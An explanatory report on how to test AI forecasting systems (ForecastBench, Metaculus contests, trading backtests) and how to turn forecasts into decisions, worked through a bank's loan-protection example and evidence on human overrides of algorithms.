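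A bank's trial takes longer, because the bank must wait a year to score one-year forecasts. If it has 500 corporate borrowers and 2% default, it will have only ten defaults, though that is enough to detect a very good model. Among the 50 borrowers rated riskiest, a model with no skill would include about one of the ten defaulters. If five are there, luck is an unlikely explanation, because the chance of such a model including at least five is about 0.2%. If only two are there, the bank needs more data, since a model with no skill would include at least two 26% of the time. As with calibration, a recession would weaken this evidence.

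### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

The AIA Forecaster answered ForecastBench's questions after the events had happened. Systems on the benchmark's public leaderboard submit their forecasts beforehand, and the research group Epoch AI points out that their training data therefore cannot contain the answers. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The rest, called dataset questions, come from databases of information such as share prices and economic statistics.

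The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems on this leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In preliminary results, 17 entries ranked above them on dataset questions.

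The test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy but also with a modest lead for either side. The institute considers parity a better reading than an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts, which makes their predictions more accurate. The AI systems have kept improving since July 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results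 had appeared by early December.

Good Judgment also criticises the choice of questions. One market question was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is very different from the unfamiliar geopolitical risks that the company's clients ask about. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making this criticism, but it is still a sound reason for a ministry to test a system on the ministry's own questions.

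Its remaining objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. The prompts for market questions include a recent price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

### The copier line

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score a system would get on ForecastBench by repeating the market price given in the prompt. ForecastBench adjusts results for question difficulty and reports them on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect forecasts score 100. In August 2026, copying the price would have scored 70.9 on market questions. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, but three-quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no better than copying.

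In a stricter test of the 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. With so many entries, a few would appear to beat the market by luck. After Dominus corrected for this, no entry demonstrably beat it. The test puts the forecasters at a slight disadvantage because it uses the market price from the day forecasts were due, while the price in their prompts was ten days older.

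Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Each looks significantly better than the market if tested alone, which is arguably fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The superforecasters had also seen the market prices. So it is quite possible that the best AI matches the superforecasters and that both add only a little information to the market price.

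Giving a model the market price can make it hard to tell how well the model forecasts on its own. On market questions, ForecastBench's own models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. A bank that wants forecasts about a private company, which has no market price, should test a system without giving it prices. A system whose forecasts are close to market prices may not be copying them, however, since a good independent forecaster would often agree with the market.

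Comparing leaderboard scores from different dates can also mislead. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* highlighted the superforecasters' lead over the nearest AI system on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen by 4.7 points, although their forecasts, made in 2024, had not changed. Dominus attributes the fall to a change in the scale, which moves as harder questions enter the pool.

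### Live contests with professional forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having professionals answer new questions each season. Its head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the AI systems and the professionals assigned to the actual outcome, and zero means they did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the ten best AI systems has done against ten professionals.

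| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the AI team typically gave about 18% less probability to the actual outcome than the professionals did. At −0.26 the difference is about 0.3%, far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals were winning by a large margin. That was true of the results available then, but Wilson (2026) did not publish the spring scores until September, in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

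Only the best AI systems match professionals, so an organisation cannot assume that a given product will. A team of all 274 systems in the summer contest scored −12.08 against the professionals, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual system.

In September 2026, AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and software. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and that the contest's forecasts reached only four months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, is also cautious, comparing such wins to exhibition results.

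### The Financial Times test on interest rates

The *Financial Times* ran a narrower test that is closer to the work of a bank or fund. It compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, with controls to keep out later information. Good Judgment reports that the AI did about as well as the market, that its explanations showed it relied heavily on market-based forecasts, and that the superforecasters did better than both.

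Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, the superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. The Fed did cut rates, but one correct forecast at 100% is weak evidence of skill. Compared with a forecast of 92%, it improves the Brier score on that question by 0.0064. If the Fed had not cut rates, it would have worsened the score by 0.1536, wiping out the gain from 24 such successes. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the expected score only if the true chance is above 96%.

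The superforecasters' longer record is more persuasive. An earlier *Financial Times* analysis found them 30% more accurate on average than futures markets on Fed decisions in 2024–2025, according to Good Judgment's *Featured > Alternative data*. But the Fed normally meets only eight times a year, so even this record covers few decisions. Both accounts also come from Good Judgment, the company whose forecasters won.

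### Questions the contests leave out

In most of these contests, forecasters predict whether something will happen. The credit committee also needs to know the effects of its own actions, such as whether demanding more collateral would make the manufacturer more likely to default. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions like this around late 2025 and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Experts there think the systems have improved since but are still less accurate than the best human forecasters.

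Such forecasts are hard to score because the bank either demands the collateral or does not, and never sees what would have happened had it chosen otherwise. The institute is trying to solve this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. This would at least show whether a system can tell a cause from a coincidence, though an economy is much harder to predict than a game.

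LLMs' long-range forecasts are also largely untested. A government planning a power station needs forecasts for decades ahead, and no LLM has existed long enough for anyone to check its forecasts over that period.

### Memorised history in trading tests

Hedge funds are the quickest to buy AI forecasts, according to a founder of Preseen in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. When they backtest a strategy, which means testing it on historical data, foreknowledge bias is especially severe because LLMs may have memorised the prices they are asked to predict.

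*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) cites evidence that LLMs can recall exact values of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from the period their training data covers. Giving such a model only the news up to the test date cannot fix this, because the model already contains the information.

One remedy is to hide the company names and dates from the model. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of LLM trading systems, describes a test of whether "blindfolded" LLMs can still trade. If the profit disappears, the model may have been relying on memory. But hiding these details may also keep it from using legitimate knowledge, such as what the company makes, so a poor result does not prove that memory produced the profit. Developers can instead train a separate model for each test date, using only text from before that date, but this takes far more work.

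*FINCOSMOS* (2026) tests agents that find their own data and build their own backtests. It uses ordinary programs to check the work and fails any run that relied on information from after the cut-off date. Using programs makes sense because LLM auditors tend to raise false alarms about sound backtests. Bridgewater's team had the same problem, and 65 of the 81 flags it checked by hand were false.

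LLM strategies usually perform worse when researchers retest them with better controls. The best-known retest, FINSABER, controlled for foreknowledge and for survivorship bias, the error of testing only on companies that still exist. This error inflates the results of almost any strategy that buys shares, since the strategy can never pick a company that went bankrupt. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) reports that much of the strategies' alpha disappeared under FINSABER's controls.

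Short tests are another problem. *FINCOSMOS* cites research showing that they overstate the returns of LLM strategies, and *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* finds that most studies of LLM trading agents test over short periods and don't control for bias. A fund should therefore give little weight to a published return from such a study, however large, although these findings don't show that LLMs are useless for trading.

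### The best of 1,000 strategies

A backtest can mislead even if no information leaks, because funds try many strategies and keep the best. The usual measure of a strategy is its Sharpe ratio, which is its average annual return above the interest on cash divided by the volatility of that return. A strategy that earns 10% a year more than cash with a volatility of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 1, which most investors would consider good.

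Suppose a fund tests 1,000 independent strategies on five years of data, and none has any skill. Their true Sharpe ratios are all zero, but luck spreads the measured ratios around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√T, where T is the number of years. For five years this is 0.447. The highest of 1,000 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so:

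Expected best Sharpe ratio = 3.24 × 1/√5 ≈ 1.45

The fund would therefore expect its best strategy to look excellent, although it is worthless. The effect grows with the number of strategies.

| Strategies without skill | Expected best Sharpe ratio over five years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 |

If the fund had tested only one strategy, a Sharpe ratio of 1.45 would be strong evidence of skill, since luck would produce a ratio that high only about once in 1,700 tries. Anyone judging a backtest therefore needs to know how many other backtests the fund ran. Similar strategies tend to succeed or fail together, so 1,000 variations on one idea count as fewer than 1,000 independent attempts.

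A fund that tries every combination of ten LLM prompts, five models, four trading rules and five test periods makes 1,000 attempts, and an agent can easily run them all without anyone keeping count. The fund should record every attempt and set aside some data that it uses only once, to test the best-performing combination. If that combination did well only by chance, its expected Sharpe ratio on the set-aside data is zero.

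The same caution applies to live results that become famous because they are exceptional. According to the Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Because the trades were live, leaked information about the future could not have helped. The developer may well be very skilled, but among a huge number of traders, a few will have spectacular records by luck.

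A live trial of the chosen strategy is better evidence than a test on past data, but a modest edge can take decades to detect. A fund that replaces its strategy after every disappointing quarter, and stops when one does well, is again choosing the best of many strategies.

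## Turning a forecast into a decision

The credit committee needs more than a well-tested forecast to decide what to do about its $100 million loan. Suppose the model's estimate of the manufacturer's chance of default within a year is now 7%, while the committee's own estimate is 15%. Protection would cost $4 million and save the bank $40 million if the manufacturer defaulted. The committee has to correct the model's estimate for any known bias and combine it with its own before it can work out whether protection is worth the price.

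### Correcting a cautious forecast

LLMs can be so cautious that their forecasts end up much too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues describe models answering 60% when about 85% would be right. They suspect this comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards answers people rate highly. In one case, OpenAI's o3 estimated the chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. It cited the index's rise in about 61% of past months and current interest payments that made a gain slightly more likely. It then listed several risks and lowered its forecast from 62% to 60%.

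The usual correction is Platt scaling, which works on log-odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number, so a 50% chance has log-odds of zero. Platt scaling is a straight line:

Corrected log-odds = a × (original log-odds) + b

A slope (a) above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, and b shifts them all up or down. Alur and colleagues set a to √3, or about 1.73, and b to zero. A forecast of 70% then changes as follows:

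1. The odds are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33, and the log-odds are 0.847.
2. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 1.467.
3. The corrected odds are e^1.467 = 4.34, so the probability is 4.34/5.34, or 81%.

This correction improved their system's Brier score on ForecastBench from 0.1140 to 0.1076, but it doesn't suit every model. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same slope to GPT-5.1 and made its Brier score 1.7% worse. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) found no clear gain from Platt scaling for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) cites work by Nel, who found that leading models erred the other way and were overconfident on 300 prediction-market questions.

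Models can also be biased towards "yes". *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average across 568 Metaculus questions. A negative b would correct this bias.

The choice of a and b could decide whether the bank makes the loan. With a slope of √3 and b at zero, the model's 7% falls to 1.1%. Suppose instead that 2% of the bank's borrowers default, and that the model's forecasts are right for typical borrowers but too close to 2% for unusual ones. The line should then leave a forecast of 2% unchanged. With the same slope, that requires a b of 2.85, and the 7% rises to 16%. The bank can find the right line only by comparing the model's past forecasts with what happened. If it has too few past cases, it is safer to use the 7% unadjusted, as the rest of this example does.

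### Combining forecasts

Averaging two forecasts helps because some of their errors cancel out. Suppose both are unbiased, meaning that neither is too high or too low on average, and their errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of r. The variance of the average's error is:

(σ² + σ² + 2rσ²)/4 = σ² × (1 + r)/2

For n such forecasts, the share of the variance that remains is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

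| Correlation of errors | Variance left with two forecasts | Variance left with ten forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 91% |

Averaging two forecasts with a correlation of 0.3 reduces the variance more than averaging any number of forecasts with a correlation of 0.9, which removes at most 10% of it.

LLMs tend to make similar errors. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the three models' errors, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging all three would leave about 85% of the error variance. Some of this correlation comes from the events themselves, because when something with a 10% chance happens, even excellent forecasters all err in the same direction. Li and colleagues tested six Claude and Qwen models and found that the models' squared errors were more closely correlated on events after their training data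 ended (0.62) than on earlier ones (0.42). On the later events, the Claude models tended to give the same cautious answers.

A bank that wants several AI forecasts should choose models whose forecasts differ. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen et al., 2026) looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models. The best mix took two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate by itself, but removing it worsened the combined forecast most because its forecasts differed more from the others. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were so similar that removing either one made little difference. The test had only 113 questions, so the same mix may not be best elsewhere.

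### When a less accurate forecast helps

The squared error of an average of several forecasts equals the average of their individual squared errors minus the variance of the forecasts. The average is therefore at least as accurate as the individual forecasts are on average, but it can be less accurate than the best one. When two forecasts are combined, giving some weight to the less accurate one helps only if r, the correlation between their errors, is below the typical error of the better forecast divided by that of the worse one.

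This rule explains why blending AI forecasts with market prices has worked in some tests and failed in others. In the blend that beat the market on the harder questions, Alur and colleagues gave the AIA Forecaster a weight of 0.33 and the market price 0.67. *ForecastGym* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, describes a blend that gave the average of four models a weight of 0.2 and the market 0.8. That blend did slightly worse than the market alone. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published Brier scores.

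| Test | AI alone | Market alone | Blend | Blending helps if r is below | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1258 | 0.1106 | 0.106 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| *ForecastGym* | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.179 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

A much weaker forecaster would have to be even more independent to help. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the average LLM forecast had about twice the market's Brier score on 208 questions, so it could help only if r, the correlation between its errors and the market's, were below 0.71.

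On ForecastBench's easier market questions, the AIA Forecaster was more accurate than the market price, and adding that price to its forecast worsened its score from 0.075 to 0.079.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested whether LLMs could improve existing forecasts, using 4,974 past questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best of their four LLMs had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts, but combining all four with those forecasts improved the score by 3.4%. In the combination, the LLMs had a total weight of about 0.20 for the quietest markets and crowds but only 0.03 for the busiest. The gain was similar on a later set of 1,173 questions, but it could have been due to chance.

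Tiwari and colleagues also found that showing an LLM the existing forecast first roughly halved the benefit of combining the two forecasts. The bank should therefore keep the committee's 15% out of the model's prompt, and ask the members for their estimates before showing them the model's 7%, since people may also be drawn towards a number they have already seen.

The bank has too few past defaults to estimate the best weights precisely. *TimeSeek* (2026) notes that a simple average can be a robust choice when the right weights are uncertain. For the loan, the simple average is 11%.

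### Setting the threshold

Protection costs $4 million whether or not the manufacturer defaults. Without it, the bank's expected loss is the chance of default (p) times $40 million. Protection is therefore worth buying if:

p × 40 > 4, or p > 10%

| Estimate | Chance of default | Expected loss without protection | Cheaper choice on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 7% | $2.8 million | No protection |
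| Simple average | 11% | $4.4 million | Protection |
| Committee | 15% | $6.0 million | Protection |

The choice depends on how much weight the model gets. If that weight is w, the combined estimate is 15% − 8% × w, which is above 10% as long as w is below 62.5%. Equal weights give an estimate of 11%, which favours buying protection. Giving the model two-thirds of the weight lowers the estimate to 9.7% and reverses the choice. As with Kozyrkov's cut-offs, the committee should agree on the weights before it sees the estimates.

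A small error near the threshold costs little on average. If the true chance is 11%, going without protection costs the bank an expected $400,000 more than buying it. In any one year, though, going without protection will either save the bank $4 million or leave it $36 million worse off.

The threshold is also an estimate. If the bank could recover more from a default and lose only $30 million, protection would be worth its cost only if the probability of default were above 13.3%, and a forecast of 11% would no longer justify it. If instead the original loss also forced the bank to raise money on bad terms, costing it another $10 million, the threshold would fall to 8%. The committee may therefore learn more from checking the value of the collateral than from refining the forecast.

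A more accurate forecast improves the decision only if it changes what the bank does. Correcting a forecast from 30% to 19% might greatly improve the Brier score, but the bank would buy protection at either probability. Tiwari and colleagues caution that better Brier scores are not proof of better decisions.

### What a range of probabilities adds

The committee might prefer a range, such as 7% to 15%, to a single figure. If it thinks both ends are equally likely, the overall chance of default is still 11%, and protection is still cheaper on average. But the range shows whether further research could change the choice. A range of 12% to 18% is all above the threshold, so the bank can buy protection without further research. A range of 7% to 15% includes the threshold, so more research might save money.

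Ranges matter more for a group of similar loans, because the model may be wrong about all of them in the same way. With 20 loans like this one, the bank should expect 1.4 defaults if the model is right and three if the committee is right. Lending to more manufacturers would not remove that uncertainty.

### Gathering more information or abstaining

Suppose an accountant could examine the manufacturer's order book and establish whether 7% or 15% is right, and the committee considers the two equally likely. Without the accountant, the bank buys protection for $4 million. With the accountant, it has two possible results:

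- If 15% is right, the bank buys protection for $4 million.
- If 7% is right, it goes without protection and has an expected loss of $2.8 million.

The average cost is $3.4 million, so the examination is worth up to $600,000. If the accountant reached the right answer only 80% of the time, the examination would be worth $280,000. An examination that could only move the estimate to 10.5% or 11.5% would be worth nothing, because the bank would buy protection either way.

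Waiting can also be expensive. If the price of protection rose to $4.5 million during the examination, even a perfectly accurate answer would be worth only $350,000, and at $5.2 million it would be worth nothing.

Disagreement between forecasts can show which facts to check. Murphy's system made five attempts to forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. The forecasts averaged 57%, but one was only 28% because it accounted for the site's use of fixed map images, which someone would have to redraw. The name did not appear by the deadline. Averaging reduced the influence of the most useful evidence, but a person who read the five explanations could have checked the point about the maps.

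Having another LLM settle the disagreement does not always work. In Murphy's preliminary tests, a version of the supervisor that had helped the AIA Forecaster did worse than a simple average.

Software can abstain by passing a case to a person, as lending software does with applicants between its two cut-offs. This makes sense when the forecast range includes the threshold and a review is worth more than it costs. The committee can't abstain in the same way, because the loan stays unprotected while it does nothing. If it waits, it should set a deadline and agree now on what it will do if no new information arrives by then.

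### Checking whether forecasts are consistent

Some errors are detectable before anyone knows the outcome, because related forecasts must obey the rules of probability. Yuan and colleagues, a team from Bridgewater and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used three checks:

- The chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%.
- If exactly one of several outcomes must occur, their chances must add up to 100%.
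- An event can't be more likely than another event that it implies. For example, default within six months can't be more likely than default within a year.

LLMs often fail these checks because they answer each question separately. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 for the chance of an event and, separately, the chance that it would not happen, the sum of the two answers typically differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points. A much smaller gap could change the loan decision. If the model gives a 7% chance of default but an 88% chance of no default, the second answer implies a 12% chance of default, which is on the other side of the threshold.

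Knowing which answer to change is harder. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, which is impossible. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction, and it improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it worse.

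Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model to read the forecasts for a group of related questions, along with the reasons for each, and revise them. The revisions reduced the inconsistencies by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Making the smallest changes needed to remove every contradiction improved the score by only 2.8%. Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile the numbers without showing it the reasons made them perfectly consistent but worsened the score by 4%.

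The greater consistency does not seem to explain the gain in accuracy, because a version trained without any reward for consistency was about as accurate. A version without access to the reasons improved the score by only 2.7%. Averaging ten separate GPT-5.1 forecasts for each question improved the score by 6.6%, and the difference between that result and the full method's could be due to chance.

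A bank can use the checks without training a model. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong and gives the committee a reason to read the explanations. Passing the checks is much weaker evidence that the answers are right, since a model that always gave 50% for an event and 50% for its opposite would always pass the first check.

### Whose losses count

The 10% threshold is based only on the bank's money. It leaves out the manufacturer's workers and suppliers, and the seller of the protection, who takes on the loss. Including them might not change the decision to hedge, but it could change the decision to demand more collateral, because that demand might push the manufacturer into default.

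The problem is more serious when a government decides about people who can't go elsewhere. In the invented benefit-fraud screen, about 15% of flagged claimants were fraudulent. Suppose stopping a fraudulent claim saves £1,000 and wrongly stopping an honest one does harm worth H. Stopping a claim is then worthwhile if:

p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × H, or p > H/(H + 1,000)

If the department counts only £50 in staff time to correct a mistake, the threshold is about 5%, and it would stop every flagged claim. If it also counts missed rent, debt and distress, and values the total harm at £3,000, the threshold is 75%, and a flag alone is far from enough to justify stopping a payment. A better forecast can't determine the right figure for H, so the people responsible for the policy have to choose it, and they should publish it so that others can object.

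### Events without a usable base rate

These methods work best when there are many similar past cases. A bank has records of manufacturers whose orders fell, but it may have none of manufacturers that lost their largest market to a new kind of sanction. It could compare the borrower with companies hit by tariffs, wars or the loss of a major customer, and get a different default rate each time. It would also have no past forecasts of such cases to use in estimating a slope for Platt scaling or weights for a blend.

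A small number of comparable cases may not be enough to show that a risk is low. If none of ten similar companies defaulted, the true chance of default could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If none of 50 did, the upper limit would be about 6%, which is below the bank's threshold.

When the evidence is that thin, the committee can ask whether there is a good case that the chance of default is below the 10% threshold, instead of asking for the exact chance. If there isn't, it may prefer an option that limits the damage across a wide range of probabilities, such as selling part of the loan.

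## Deciding whether a human should have the last word

The committee could average its 15% estimate with the model's 7%, follow the model, ignore it, or read its forecast and then decide freely. Most organisations mean the last option when they talk about keeping a human in charge. Deciding freely improves on following the model only if the members correct more errors than they introduce.

### What people can add

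The members may have private information, meaning relevant facts that the model lacks. For example, the manufacturer's finance director might mention over lunch that a large customer is leaving, which no database will contain. People can also notice that a case is unlike those the model learned from. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema on a given night. However good the formula is, anyone who learns the person has just broken a leg should overrule it.

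Other reasons for human control have little to do with forecasting. Someone has to decide how much harm to honest claimants is acceptable in order to stop a fraud, and someone has to answer for the result.

### Formulas against experts

Meehl also made the classic case against relying on expert judgement. His 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well trained professionals and simple formulas predicted outcomes such as who would break parole. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. In 2000, Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies, mostly in medicine and psychology. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and professionals in 6% to 16%, with little difference in the rest.

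A formula's great advantage is that it gives the same facts the same weight every time, whereas an underwriter may judge the same application differently on Monday and Friday. People also overrule the formula too often, because of details that seem important but predict little.

Still, a formula can match people without being very accurate. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Dressel and Farid asked 400 people online to read short descriptions of defendants and predict who would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time. COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool widely used in American courts, was right 65% of the time.

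### Pairs usually trail the better partner

Complementarity means that a person and a model together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines how common this is by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

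The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments and updates the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results as of October 2026, covering 420 papers on generative AI. Both analyses measure effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
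|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI therefore helped people, but on average an organisation would have done better to use either the person or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. A bank that compares its assisted underwriters only with unassisted ones would see an improvement but could miss that the model does better alone.

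The margins of error overlap, so the larger loss in 2026 isn't good evidence that pairs are getting worse. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects in the new analysis allow a comparison with the better partner, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so most of the models in it are probably older than the best current ones.

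The comparison is also demanding because researchers identify the better partner after seeing the scores. An organisation has to test both beforehand to find out which is better.

The averages combine very different results across tasks. In the 2024 analysis, pairs beat both partners by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* found a similar link between forecasting well and recognising when a model would help.

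If this explanation is right, letting people overrule AI does the most harm on tasks where AI now outperforms them, and the number of such tasks is growing.

### How much two 80% judges can gain

An underwriter and a model that are each right 80% of the time may gain nothing from working together, or they may reach 100%. In the table of ten invented loan applications, the underwriter gets the last two wrong, and each of the three models also gets two wrong.

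| Application | Underwriter | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 7 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 8 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 9 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Best possible accuracy with the underwriter | – | 80% | 90% | 100% |

Model A can't help because it makes the same mistakes as the underwriter. Model C is right about every application the underwriter gets wrong, but the bank gets all ten right only if it always picks the correct answer when they disagree.

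If the errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases, exactly one is right in 32%, and both are wrong in 4%. Let q be the share of disagreements in which the bank picks the right answer:

Accuracy of the pair = 64% + 32% × q

Picking at random (q = 50%) gives 80%, no better than either alone. Picking correctly three times out of four gives 88%, and always picking correctly gives 96%. An underwriter who picks wrong more often than right makes the pair worse than either partner alone.

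The same arithmetic applies to an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, in which people classified pictures of birds and tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The last two columns are estimates that assume that errors were independent and that people kept any answer they shared with the AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Right answer picked when only one was right | Needed to match the better partner |
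|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 86% | 61% |
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 60% | 69% |

On the reviews, people picked the right answer more often than chance, but they would have done better to follow the AI every time because it was right in most of the disagreements.

### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

People can tell more easily which answer is right when they have private information, but bail decisions show how rarely they use it well. An American bail judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, based on the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. As with rejected loan applicants, nobody learns what jailed defendants would have done if released. But many courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so researchers can compare strict and lenient judges who saw similar defendants.

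Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used such a comparison to test an algorithm on past cases. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court. Stricter judges jailed more defendants, but the extra detainees came from across the whole range of risk. Choosing them by predicted risk would have reduced crime by the same amount with 48.2% as many extra detentions.

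That study could not show what judges do with an algorithm's advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a large mid-Atlantic city where judges received a risk score and a recommendation and often overrode them. It compares the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share, so a lenient judge doesn't look worse just for releasing more people. It estimates the missing outcomes for detained defendants from the results of judges with different release rates.

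Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have told the two groups apart by counting overrides. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, which the algorithm did not use, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

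So a policy that lets every judge override the algorithm, or none, leads to worse decisions than a selective one. The court would do best to learn from the 10% who override it well and restrict the rest, but it first has to identify that 10%.

### Discretion in lending

*Rise of the Machines* (2024) gives a reason to question sending only hard loan applications to underwriters. In a randomised experiment on car loans, an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriters and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky, complex ones. A hard case therefore justifies human review only if the reviewer can get new information, such as payslips.

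*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested the effect of human discretion with 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. All received credit scores and suggested credit limits from the same machine-learning model. A random half also received a slider for adjusting the model's figures to reflect their own knowledge.

Customers of the suppliers with the slider improved more in payment behaviour and credit scores. But the improvement in credit risk came only from private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. For other borrowers, the extra discretion made no clear difference, presumably because the model already had most of the useful information.

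Where suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but also gained more future orders. They may have accepted the risk on purpose, since the model predicted late payment and did not account for sales. Suppliers without the slider could often still depart from the model's advice, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. It also lasted only a few months, and Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that provided the scores.

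*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures what loan officers add to a more powerful system, using small-business loans that a Chinese lender approved in 2024. The lender's AI drew on more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much and at what rate. A loan officer then interviewed the applicant for about 30 minutes and made the final decision.

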